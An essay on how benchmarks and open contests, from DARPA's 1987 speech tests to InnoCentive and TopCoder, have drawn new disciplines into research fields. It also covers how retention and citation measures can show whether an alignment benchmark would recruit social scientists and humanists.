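# How benchmarks and competitions bring new disciplines into a research problem, and how to design alignment benchmarks for social scientists and humanists

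## Benchmarks, shared tasks and what it means to recruit a discipline

A benchmark is a task, a dataset and a metric that a research community uses to compare methods. Researchers on document search and speech recognition were among the first to use benchmarks, and much artificial intelligence (AI) research now centres on them. Anyone who can get the data can usually submit an answer, so a benchmark can attract people from fields that had never worked on the problem. Some researchers hope to use benchmarks to draw social scientists and humanists into AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with acceptable values. Their chances depend partly on whether earlier contests brought in new fields, and what harm they did to the fields already there.

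### A small example

Suppose that a government agency wants programs that turn speech into text. It sets a task, transcribing recorded sentences, and collects recordings together with their correct transcripts. It gives most of this dataset to the competing teams and keeps the rest as a hidden test set, which it withholds from entrants and uses only for scoring. One team's program then receives a hidden recording of 100 words and makes 12 mistakes: it replaces seven words with others, drops three, and adds two that nobody spoke. The metric is the rule that turns this output into a score. In speech recognition the usual metric is the word error rate, which is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the correct transcript:

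(7 + 3 + 2) / 100 = 12%

If a second team's program scores 9%, it takes the higher place on the leaderboard, the public ranking of entries by score. A shared task is an organised round in which several teams attempt the same task and the organisers score them all in the same way. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, counted 67 shared tasks at three language-processing conferences in 2020, and note that some research areas call them challenges or evaluation campaigns. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, count a dataset and a metric as a benchmark only if a community beyond their makers has adopted them.

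The score depends on choices that seem like minor details. The program above got 90 of the 100 words right, since the two extra words do not reduce the number of correct ones, so its makers could advertise 90% correct while a rival pointed to 12% error. David Pallett of the US National Bureau of Standards had to settle many such scoring questions for the first American speech benchmarks. His *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* explains that, from 1988, a system running without a grammar no longer lost marks for confusing words that sound alike. It also includes a warning from Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher in Ottawa. Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser that dropped 26.9% of the words, and found that the standard way of lining up output and transcript would show only 0.16% dropped. He preferred to report the percentage of words correct because that figure came out almost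 exactly right, although it ignores insertions. In *Benchmarking*, by Church, Liberman and Kordoni (2021), John Makhoul, who worked on one of the first competing systems, recalls that the choice of metric was contentious before the field settled on word error rate.

A metric can be exact without measuring what matters. Pallett quotes the observation that good systems made a large share of their errors by dropping the word "the", mostly without harm to the meaning. Word error rate counts a dropped "the" and a dropped "not" equally. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the concept people take it to measure. In transcription the gap between score and concept is small enough to tolerate, but for a concept such as fairness or good advice it could be the main problem.

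### How the method began

Shared test collections are older than the speech contests. Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* traces them to the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon assembled 1,400 abstracts of aerospace articles and 200 queries to find the best way of indexing documents. In speech recognition, the method grew out of distrust between researchers and their funders.

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He complained that the field offered funders glamour but produced little sure knowledge. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on 45 interviews and archives, argues that Pierce's criticism largely eliminated interest in funding such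 work from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last attempt between 1972 and 1975. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, returned to speech recognition with a small budget in 1985. Its programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in which teams would try to reach the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

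According to Koch and Peterson, Sears's colleague Charles Wayne then held the first contest in 1987, between two systems. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) entered a program built on hand-written rules. BBN, an engineering company, entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings how sounds and words tend to follow one another. The statistical system won narrowly, to general surprise, and won decisively in 1988 after DARPA invited five more teams.

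The organisers' own papers describe a less direct contest. Pallett records in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* that the test material went only to CMU and BBN, in the last week of February 1987, and that each could score itself with its own software. BBN's "speaker-dependent" system had trained on the voices it would be tested on and CMU's "speaker-independent" system had not, so Pallett gave them different speakers. Only later rounds brought the tests together.

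| Round | Recorded test sentences | Sentences common to both kinds of system | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1987 | 100 from 4 speakers (BBN); 100 from 10 other speakers (CMU) | None | Each site's own software |
| October 1987 | 200 for speaker-dependent systems; 160 for speaker-independent ones | 100 | Standard software |
| June 1988 | 300 from 12 speakers | All 300 | Standard software |

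The closest thing to a direct comparison in March 1987 was a side test in which three people read sentences aloud at both laboratories. Even there, BBN first adapted its system to their voices. CMU reported its results on the recorded sentences about a month after BBN. A narrow lead for BBN under those conditions could have come from either its easier test or a better method.

Other details of the familiar story also need adjusting. In the foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March workshop, the organiser Lee Baumann names the programme manager as Commander Sears, not Wayne, and calls the March tests a dress rehearsal. But the witnesses agree on the contrast of methods. Makhoul, who was on BBN's side, also remembers a 1987 workshop that set a rule-based method against a trainable one, and the CMU team's paper in the proceedings describes a pronunciation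 lexicon built with more than 150 rules. By April 1988 CMU was reporting results for a second system, SPHINX, which Kai-Fu Lee had built on hidden Markov models. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *June 1988 Benchmark Tests*, a short technical note, traces that round's treatment of sound-alike words to Lee's dissertation. So by the time DARPA had one test for every laboratory, CMU, which had represented the rule-based approach, already had a statistical system.

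Koch and Peterson seem right about the two methods and about which of them prevailed, but describing 1987 as a clean contest is a simplification. It took three rounds and fifteen months to produce a comparison that could properly be called a shared task, so a new benchmark may not work at the first attempt.

Accounts differ on the name. Koch and Peterson attach "Common Task Framework" to DARPA's scheme, Raji and colleagues credit the term to Fred Jelinek of IBM, and the linguist Mark Liberman, who has written much of this history, prefers "Common Task Method". Raji and colleagues, following the statistician David Donoho, list three parts: a public training dataset, a set of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores their submissions. The referee was a response to Pierce's distrust. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS),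 the arrangement was an attempt to insure against fraud, but its more important effect was to lower barriers to entry. A newcomer with a good score no longer needed a reputation in the field.

### Why alignment might want other disciplines

Alignment is partly an engineering problem, but it also raises questions that engineers have no special training to answer. A programmer can check whether a chatbot obeyed an instruction to be brief, but it takes other skills to decide whether the chatbot should tell a worried parent what a teenager said in confidence, or whose view should count when users in two countries disagree about the answer. Psychologists know a good deal about how the wording of a question alters people's judgements, which matters because developers train models on such judgements. Political theorists have long argued over how to decide fairly when people will not agree, and literary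 scholars and historians are used to texts that can be read in more than one way. These are reasons to involve such scholars, but they don't show that a benchmark is the way to do it, since a laboratory can also hire a few.

### Four roles for an outsider

People from another field can take part in a benchmark as solvers, who submit entries; task authors, who write the test; labellers, who supply the answers; or judges, who assess the entries. The same people may hold more than one role. In 1987 BBN and CMU were the solvers, but BBN had also written the sentences that the speakers read, and both laboratories had the full set. Pallett reports that some grammars in the March tests fitted that full set, including the test sentences, so the test set was not wholly hidden. Parra Escartín and colleagues list this sort of overlap between organisers and entrants among the risks of shared tasks.

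The speech tests did not need labellers, because the script that a speaker read aloud was the correct answer. Alignment has no equivalent, so somebody must judge which reply to the worried parent is better. Labelling is therefore the role that outsiders are most likely to be given, and the one most easily mistaken for recruitment.

Suppose a machine-learning laboratory writes a set of questions and a rating scale, then pays 400 sociologists to rate 50 chatbot replies each. It averages the 20,000 ratings into an answer key, and every team that enters the contest comes from machine learning. The sociologists collect their fees and return to their own research. Any who noticed that the scale combined two different things had no way to change it, and entrants could do well without reading any sociology. Hundreds of sociologists would have contributed to the benchmark without bringing sociology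 into the problem. Something similar happened on a larger scale with ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs that transformed research on computer vision. Koch and Peterson note that its makers had crowds of low-paid online workers do the labelling, which did not bring a new discipline into the field.

Borrowing a discipline's data does not recruit the discipline. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who remarked that many machine-learning researchers had tried to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

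Solvers can have more influence than their title suggests. TREC is a series of shared tasks on document search that the US standards institute NIST proposed after a request from DARPA in 1991. Its organisers chose which documents to label partly on the basis of the solvers' entries, and applied lessons from one year's dataset to the next. Labellers could gain influence in a similar way if the organisers let them reject or rewrite questions, which would make them task authors. It is therefore more important to find out what the people in each role had the power to change than to count them.

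### Recruitment, narrowing and displacement

An outside discipline is a field whose members did not work on the problem before the benchmark. A benchmark has recruited it if the answer to three questions is yes:

- Did members of the discipline enter?
- Did their arrival change how people work on the problem?
- Did some of them stay?

Entry is the easiest to show, but a prize can attract many newcomers who do no further work on the problem. Staying is measured by retention, the share of newcomers still working on the problem after a stated time. If 40 economists enter a contest and 10 are still publishing on its problem three years later, three-year retention is 25%.

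Change is the hardest to establish, because a field may have been changing anyway. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and at the March 1987 workshop MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was presenting work on them alongside BBN. Statistical methods may already have been gaining ground when statistically minded researchers came into speech and language work, and DARPA's tests may have hastened the shift. Asking about change is still necessary, because a sociologist could enter an alignment benchmark, learn to tune models as the other entrants do and stay for ten years without bringing any sociology to the problem.

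A benchmark can pass on all three counts and still do damage, through narrowing or displacement. Narrowing means that a field pursues a smaller range of questions, methods or values. Displacement means that the incumbent discipline, which worked on the problem before the benchmark existed, loses influence or members as another takes over. Either can happen without the other. A field may keep all its old members but have them all work to raise one score, or a new discipline may take it over and leave it with more methods than before. In speech and language research, linguists lost much of their influence as the newcomers flourished. Kenneth Church helped to found a workshop in 1993 for researchers who worked from large collections of text, and he recalled that all they wanted at the time was a seat at the table. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reprints his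 later verdict that they may have been too successful, and that "there is no longer much room for anything else."

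## How to tell whether a benchmark has recruited a discipline

Church judged his own field from memory. To check his verdict, we would have to count the people who entered the field, by the fields they came from, and those who were still there some years later, as well as the ideas and citations that passed between the fields. Church's field, computational linguistics or natural language processing (NLP), is unusually easy to study this way. Its professional society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), keeps an online archive, the ACL Anthology, of papers from its own conferences and many others.

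### Counting who came

The organisers of a new contest can ask entrants for their field on the registration form. For an old contest, researchers have to infer it from the entrants' earlier publications. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) inferred fields this way for the people who wrote 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They sorted each author's earlier papers into three groups: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90% of those papers in one group got that group's label. Everyone else got the labels of their two most common groups.

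By this count, teams that included social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists, wrote 28.5% of the papers on societal questions in 2014 and 5.8% in 2024. Computer scientists may have taken up such questions faster, so the fall does not show that social scientists left. These teams addressed societal questions in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for teams of computer scientists alone. That may be because researchers who already care about such questions seek out collaborators from the social sciences and humanities.

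Used to measure recruitment, the 90% rule would leave out the most committed recruits. A sociologist who arrives with five sociology papers and then writes 45 on machine learning has 90% of their papers in computer science, and so counts as a computer scientist. Markus and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they suggest that their method may class some computational social scientists as computer scientists. Fixing each person's label at the date of entry avoids this.

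A count of newcomers also needs a baseline. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), a survey of the Anthology, found that around 48% of authors were publishing there for the first time in most years from 1988 to 2004, so half the names at a conference could be new in an ordinary year. The useful comparison is between the number of newcomers from the outside discipline and the number in the years before the contest.

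### Following them afterwards

In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky made the fullest attempt to trace what happened to such newcomers. They took about 13,000 Anthology papers by some 11,000 authors, dropped the papers from before 1980, and ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together. Two senior researchers labelled the 100 topics it produced and discarded 27 that had no real subject, such as a list of pronouns, leaving 73. A paper counted towards a topic if the model attributed at least a tenth of it to that topic, and an author belonged to every topic they had written on.

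For each year, they counted the people who had written on each pair of topics, then grouped years with similar patterns. This gave four periods: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. The second period coincides with a series of US government evaluations that extended DARPA's approach from speech recognition to language. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), programs read messages and filled in templates about the events described. In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task, people asked a computer aloud about flights and fares. DARPA also ran workshops to bring speech and language researchers together.

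Anderson and colleagues tracked where people went by counting the authors who wrote on one topic in a three-year period and on another in the next. In the early 1980s, most of the movement was between older work on language understanding and classic linguistic subjects such as syntax. Authors then moved into the government topics, and from MUC into work on metrics and experimental methods. Later, people who had worked on MUC took up finding names of people and places in text, which they treated as a machine learning problem.

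These flows are the study's best evidence that the evaluations changed how people worked, because the same individuals appear before and after the change. They can't show why anyone moved, or distinguish speech engineers who brought statistics with them from linguists who learned it. Only the engineers would count as recruits from outside.

For retention, the study used the Jaccard overlap: the number of authors who published in both of two successive three-year periods, divided by the number who published in either. Suppose that 100 people published in 1989–1991 and 120 in 1992–1994, and that 60 of them appear in both lists. The lists contain 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 different people, so the overlap is

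60 / 160 = 37.5%

even though 60% of the first group stayed. Anderson and colleagues argue that the measure allows for the field's growth, because it divides by the number of authors. That is true only while growth is steady. If *r* is the share of the first group who stay, and *g* is the size of the second group relative to the first, the overlap equals *r* / (1 + *g* − *r*). With 200 people in the second period instead of 120, and the same 60 staying, it drops to 60 / 240 = 25%. A slowdown in growth could therefore pass for an improvement in retention.

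The calculation includes only authors with at least ten papers, although the reported trend is similar without that restriction. The overlap jumped when the government evaluations began and fell when they ended, but it settled above its earlier level. After 2002 it climbed to its highest point.

The Jaccard overlap mixes newcomers with established authors, so it cannot show whether the speech researchers stayed. To find out, Anderson and colleagues looked at the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the Anthology in 1989, 25 of whom were speech recognition researchers. After the evaluations ended, 16 of those 25 never published at the ACL conferences again. The other nine (36%) stayed, mostly by moving from speech towards language topics.

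They conclude that a "large percentage" of the speech scientists remained. Earlier in the same paper they write of losing the majority, which is more accurate, since only nine of the 25 stayed. Even 36% is probably too high for speech newcomers as a whole. The sample included only people with more than eight papers in the Anthology, which favors those who stayed for another decade and excludes anyone who gave one paper at one workshop. With only 25 people in the sample, each one also changes the result by four percentage points.

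It is harder to say whether 36% is low for a field like this one. Anderson and colleagues give no figure for the natural comparison group, the 25 prolific newcomers who were not speech researchers. Turnover was high in general. *The State of NLP Literature* reports that the median author from 1991 to 2006 had been publishing in the Anthology for two years. The nine who stayed are still good evidence of some recruitment, since they changed subject rather than just continuing to attend.

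The 16 who left may have continued the same research and published it elsewhere, since speech researchers have their own conferences. In *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing*, Chrupała (2023) measured the proportion of Anthology papers with words such as "speech" or "spoken" in the title. The proportion peaked at about 20% in 1989, which Chrupała attributed to the Anthology's inclusion of that year's DARPA workshop, with 79 papers. Some of the 25 may have "entered" because the archive included a workshop that their funder wanted them to attend, and "left" when the workshops stopped, while working on speech recognition throughout.

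Tracking researchers by topic instead of by venue avoids much of this problem. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) used a language model to decide which papers from 23 venues were about NLP, based on their titles and abstracts, with the venue hidden. Of 5,403 researchers established in the field by 2020, 4,181 (77%) published at least one more NLP paper in 2021–2026. Over the same years, the share of their papers at ACL venues fell from nearly 80% to 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose to 31%. Anyone tracking only the ACL conferences would have mistaken some of this shift for researchers leaving the field. However, about a fifth of the machine-learning conference papers that the model classed as NLP were about something else.

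Jurgens also studied newcomers, defining them as people with at least three first-author papers on NLP. This definition is sensible for studying where committed newcomers publish, but it wouldn't work for measuring retention after a contest, because it excludes everyone who tried once and gave up.

### Looking for ideas that cross

The remaining step is to look at what the field draws on. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined about 77,000 NLP papers and the 3.1 million citations in them, using software to assign each cited paper to one or more of 23 fields. They summarise the spread with a citation diversity index. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of citations going to each field, the index is

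1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

This is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is 0 if every citation goes to one field and approaches 1 as citations spread evenly across many fields.

Computer science received about 54% of NLP's citations in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that two other fields split the rest equally:

1990: 1 − (0.54² + 0.23² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.60

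2020: 1 − (0.83² + 0.085² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.30

Wahle and colleagues report a headline fall of about this size, from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. But in the body of the paper, the index for outgoing citations falls by only 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, and 0.31 is the figure for incoming citations, those that other papers make to NLP. The reported index for outgoing citations over the whole period is 0.57, but 81.8% of those citations went to computer science, which by the formula should keep the index below about 0.33. The raw shares leave little doubt about the direction of change, but the index values are not safe to quote alone.

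The index is also little help in tracking a particular discipline, because it barely changes with where the citations outside computer science go. With computer science at 83%, it must lie between 0.28, if all other citations go to a single field, and 0.31, if they spread evenly over the remaining 22. The shares themselves are more informative. Linguistics received 60.3% of NLP's citations outside computer science in 2000 and 26.9% in 2020, and much of the share it lost went to mathematics. A benchmark meant to recruit psychologists should be judged by a measure such as psychology's share of all citations, which for NLP was 2.6% over the whole period.

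By contrast, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the diversity of citations stayed largely unchanged between 2000 and 2024 in all five subfields it compared, including NLP. The study covered 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. It used Shannon entropy, another measure of how evenly citations are spread, but the difference in formula probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because entropy would also fall sharply in the 1990 and 2020 example above.

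The subject labels are a more likely cause. Li and colleagues divided research into much finer subjects, so an NLP paper that replaced its linguistics references with a mixture of computer vision and information systems could look as diverse as before. They also calculated diversity paper by paper, and covered only 7,280 NLP papers, all from three major conferences. Some of their labels look doubtful, since they make computational mechanics a leading source for computer vision. The broad fields used by Wahle and colleagues are more useful for judging whether linguists or psychologists have influence in NLP, and their finding of a decline seems the better guide.

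A large field attracts many citations simply because of its size. One correction is to divide the actual number of citations from one field to another by the number expected if authors chose papers without regard to field. If NLP papers make up 30% of the papers available, then 1,000 citations from machine-learning papers should include about 300 to NLP, and an actual count of 114 gives a ratio of 0.38. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports this ratio for machine learning's citations to NLP in 2022–2024, while NLP papers cited one another about twice as often as expected. Using a similar ratio, Li and colleagues found that NLP's citations to machine learning rose from 0.6 to 1.1 times the expected number. Influence between two fields can apparently run mostly one way, which a single diversity score would not show.

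Citation totals for a whole field also hide how unevenly its papers cite other disciplines. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) looked at papers that mention democracy or democratisation, a subject on which political theorists might be expected to have some influence. Computer science accounted for only 48.4% of the citations. But 181 of the papers cited no work from outside their own disciplines and another 88 cited exactly one, so nearly all the outside citations came from the remaining 220.

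Many citations involve little engagement with the cited work. In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026) tried to measure depth of engagement in 2,031 papers that combine NLP with social science. They classified each citation by its purpose and the section it appeared in, then used both to predict how deeply the paper engaged with the cited work on a five-point scale. About 64% of the citations fell on the lowest level and only about 2% on the top two. Authors generally engaged more deeply with work from their own discipline. They tended to take their methods from it and to use outside work to support a claim or define a term.

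One of their examples shows deeper use. Programmers often delete very common words, including pronouns, before analysing a text. One paper kept the pronouns because psychologists had found that depressed people use them differently. Recruitment is supposed to bring this kind of change, where a finding from another discipline alters a technical decision. The automatic ratings are rough, since the model exactly matched the human rating only 56% of the time, but a person could read a sample of contest entries and look for similar cases.

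### What else was changing

A benchmark could do well on all these measures without having caused the change. In the early 1990s, funding and testing arrived together. DARPA strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend its workshops, and nobody could attend MUC without taking the test. Anderson and colleagues attribute the jump in retention to the funding, and grants with no test attached might have kept the same speech researchers for just as long. They attribute the second rise in retention, after 2002, to industry interest and government money rather than to new evaluations.

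The citation record has similar problems. A small field has to cite its neighbours, while a big one has plenty of its own work to cite, and NLP has grown. Jurgens counts about 975 papers at the main ACL venues in 2015 and over 8,700 in 2025. Wahle and colleagues found that the share of NLP papers' citations going to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, but that rise only brought the field up to the average for all 23 fields. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, spread through NLP over the same years and gave its researchers good reason to read more computer science. Benchmarks may also have contributed to the narrowing, but these counts can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

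Wahle and colleagues found that the average diversity index across the 23 fields rose by 0.08 while NLP's fell, so NLP's decline was not part of a general change in how academics cite. Still, older and larger fields such as psychology and mathematics differ from NLP in too many ways to show what NLP would have been like without benchmarks. No comparison field had NLP's money, growth and neural networks without also having shared tests. A closer comparison might be possible within one field, between topics that acquired a shared task and topics of similar size and funding that did not.

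Unlike historians, organisers of a new benchmark can record who works on the problem, and what those people cite, before the contest opens. They should use several measures, since each fails in a different way.

| Measure | What it detects | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrants by field | Arrival of outsiders | Many authors are new in any year; long-serving recruits may get relabelled as insiders |
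| Follow-up of named newcomers | Retention | Leaving a conference can look like leaving the problem; samples of prolific authors overstate staying |
| Jaccard overlap | Turnover in the whole field | Falls when growth speeds up; mixes newcomers with old hands |
| Author flow between topics | Movement of people into new kinds of work | Gives no reason for the move |
| Citation diversity index | Concentration of citations in a few fields | Mostly follows the largest field's share; depends on how finely the labels divide research |
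| Observed-to-expected citations | Exchange between two fields, corrected for size | Gives a passing mention the same weight as a borrowed method |
| Rated depth of citation | Use of another field's ideas | Depends on rough judgements about why an author cited something |

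## Who enters an open contest, and what draws them

Some of the most detailed evidence on who enters open contests, and how well they do, comes from two commercial platforms, InnoCentive for problems in laboratory science and TopCoder for programming. Neither set out to bring a new discipline into a field, but both recorded who failed as well as who won.

### Outsiders on InnoCentive

InnoCentive began in 2001 as an offshoot of the drug company Eli Lilly. Companies used it to publish research problems that their own scientists had usually failed to solve, and offered cash prizes averaging about $30,000. Anyone could register. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, tracked 166 problems from 26 companies. Of up to 80,000 registered members, 14,659 opened the full statement of at least one problem, 993 submitted a solution, and 59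 won awards for solutions to 49 of the problems.

About 7% of the people who read a problem in full submitted an entry, and 6% of those entrants won. At the same entry rate, a benchmark for sociologists would need more than 700 readers to get 50 entries.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the 993 submitters and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked solvers to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the problem was inside their field of expertise (1), at its boundary (4) or outside it (7). The average answer was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working in or near their own field.

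Simply comparing the winners with the losers could mislead. Suppose that chemists enter any chemistry problem that looks interesting, while physicists enter only when they already have a good idea. The physicists would win more often even if physics gave them no advantage. To correct for this kind of self-selection, Jeppesen and Lakhani used a two-stage model, the Heckman probit, which estimates two equations together:

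a person submits if *a* + *bz* + *u* > 0

a submitter wins if *c* + *dx* + *v* > 0

*z* stands for things that might affect entry, such as the size of the prize and the number of problems the person had opened before, and *x* for things that might affect winning, such as distance, gender and hours worked. *u* and *v* stand for everything unmeasured, such as confidence. The model estimates how strongly *u* and *v* are correlated and adjusts the second equation for that correlation.

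The correction includes distance only in its second equation, because nobody had asked the people who didn't submit how far the problem was from their field. It therefore can't rule out the explanation about the choosy physicists. The published counts also imply that the first equation treats only the 320 survey respondents as submitters and misclassifies the other 673 submitters as people who didn't submit.

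The coefficient on distance is 0.087, with a standard error of 0.045, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.175 and just includes zero. Jeppesen and Lakhani say that each step up the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, although a coefficient of this size fits better with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the probability. Going from one end of the scale to the other would then add about 20 points. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (2007), an earlier paper on the same contests by Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, used a simpler model without the correction and put the increase at 10%. With no adjustment, the correlation between distance and winning among the 320 was only 0.088.

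These figures are good evidence that outsiders who chose to enter did no worse than insiders, but much weaker evidence that they did better. Women had a larger and statistically clearer advantage over men, but only seven winning women answered the survey, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when they were confident of winning.

The case for inviting a variety of people is stronger. Lakhani and colleagues compared solved and unsolved problems and found that the variety of scientific interests among submitters best predicted success. An increase of one standard deviation in that variety raised the chance of a solution by 39%. The number of submissions made no significant difference once they accounted for variety.

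### Why an outsider might see the answer

Jeppesen and Lakhani draw on research on problem solving to explain why people can solve problems far from their own field. People differ in how they represent a problem and in the rules they use to search for an answer. For example, a circle of radius 1 has the equation *x*² + *y*² = 1 in ordinary coordinates, but just *r* = 1 if we describe each point by its distance and direction from the centre. A rectangle is easy to describe in the first system and awkward in the second, so someone who knows only one system will find some shapes needlessly hard to describe.

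Neither a company nor the toxicologists it consulted could work out what an abnormality in a drug study meant for the drug's toxicity. A protein crystallographer on InnoCentive solved the problem with methods common in her field. About 73% of winners likewise adapted an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. A similar share of losers did too, but the solutions they adapted presumably didn't suit the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that success would fall again among solvers from even more distant fields, few of whom chose to enter.

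These problems were also unusually suitable for outsiders. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a self-contained statement of two or three pages, with explicit criteria for success. The company then judged the entries, and because it had already tried the obvious approaches, it may have favoured any that looked different. Solvers did not have to keep taking part, and 87.5% of the winners won only once. The system rewarded answers to the question as written, so it would have been no use to a philosopher who thought an alignment question was badly posed.

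### How many rivals to invite

More entrants bring more variety, but they also lower each person's chance of winning, which could discourage effort. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, where several hundred programmers at a time had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against one another. Some rooms ended up with 15 people and others with 20, partly because some registrants didn't turn up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, while adjusting for skill. Their data covered 9,661 room results on 645 problems.

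Some invented numbers show why the kind of problem should matter. Say that each entrant has a 5% chance of finding an exceptional solution to a hard problem. With 10 entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and with 40 entrants it is 87%. Even if the bigger crowd discourages everyone, so that each person's chance drops to 4%, the total is still 80%. But on a routine problem, where each entrant has a 50% chance, 10 entrants make success 99.9% certain and any more can only reduce effort.

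The results on TopCoder roughly followed this pattern. The average score was 283 points, and each extra rival lowered it by 4.6. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues then separated problems that needed one type of technique, such as geometry, from those that combined several. It was harder to predict who would win the combined problems, or how.

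| Change in score for each added rival | Average entry | Best entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems needing one type of technique | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several types | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically clear, although the gain of 2.2 points is small and could be due to chance. If this extends to alignment, a benchmark on an open-ended question should be open to everyone, while one on a problem with a well-known approach might do better with a few committed teams. That is a big extrapolation, though, because the contests lasted just over an hour. Nearly all the rooms also had between 15 and 20 people, so the results provide little evidence about the difference between 20 entrants and 2,000.

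Boudreau and colleagues also focused mainly on the best entry, which is what a company pays for. Someone trying to recruit a discipline needs to care about the average entrant too, because a newcomer who made a half-hearted attempt and finished 300th has little reason to return.

### Money and other inducements

Large prizes can draw many entrants. The $1 million Netflix Prize drew 5,169 individuals and teams. But money seems to matter less than one might expect to entrants in most contests. Only about a third of TopCoder's contests of this type had cash prizes, and its executives saw little difference in performance between contests with prizes and those without. Programmers also competed for a public rating, which companies such as Google encouraged some job applicants to obtain.

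*Biomedical image analysis competitions* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of entrants to a set of 2021 contests in medical image analysis, taken before they knew their rankings. The 249 respondents could choose several reasons for taking part.

| Reason for entering | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Exchanging knowledge | 70% |
| Comparing their method with others | 65% |
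| Access to data | 52% |
| A share in the contest's publication | 50% |
| Winning | 42% |
| Networking | 31% |
| Prize money | 16% |

Some of the contests offered no prize money, which lowers the last figure. Still, the figure fits with *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020), which reports that its author, a contest organiser, had received one enquiry about the size of the prizes in 20 years.

The survey covered only people who had entered, so it provides no evidence of what would have attracted those who stayed away. Nearly half of the respondents had trained in computer science, and most of the others had trained in some kind of engineering. Medicine was one of the less common backgrounds, and only 22% of the teams included an expert in the subject of the images. The ranking of reasons therefore mostly reflects what appeals to people who build image-analysis software.

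Money may matter more to people outside the field. For *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (2019), Blasco, Endres and colleagues wanted programmers with no biology background to improve biologists' software. They reasoned that a biology publication would not appeal to such people, so they offered $8,500 to $20,000 per contest on TopCoder. The three contests attracted 34, 85 and 33 participants. The winner of the first reduced the computing needed to group 100,000 antibody sequences more than 100,000-fold. An earlier TopCoder contest on immunology offered only $6,000 in prizes. None of its participants was a professional computational biologist, according to *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics* (2013), and *Changing the rules of the game* reports that some entries ran over 1,000 times faster than existing methods.

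These cases show who entered a contest, but not whether they kept working on the problem afterward. The programmers improved a tool for biologists and may have done no further work on antibodies. Blasco and colleagues also needed an agreed metric that could give entrants immediate feedback, and they acknowledge that even computational biology often lacks one.

The prize was only part of the attraction, because TopCoder already had a large community of people who enjoyed contests. Kaggle, a similar platform for data science, has the same advantage. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) counted a median of 12 teams per challenge across 249 medical imaging challenges, but a median of 1,347 for those on Kaggle. Historians and anthropologists probably have no comparable contest community, so they may not notice a prize unless they hear of it through their own societies and journals.

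What draws people to a contest can also affect the quality of their entries. Acar (2019), in a later study of InnoCentive, *Motivations and Solution Appropriateness in Crowdsourcing Challenges for Innovation*, found that people who entered for enjoyment or external rewards tended to submit solutions that met the stated requirements. Those who wanted to learn or to do some good tended to submit less suitable ones. Lakhani and colleagues likewise found that enjoyment and a desire for the prize money were associated with winning. Anyone moving into a new field has a lot to learn, though, so organisers who want recruits may have to accept some weak entries at first.

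### Which inducements count towards a career

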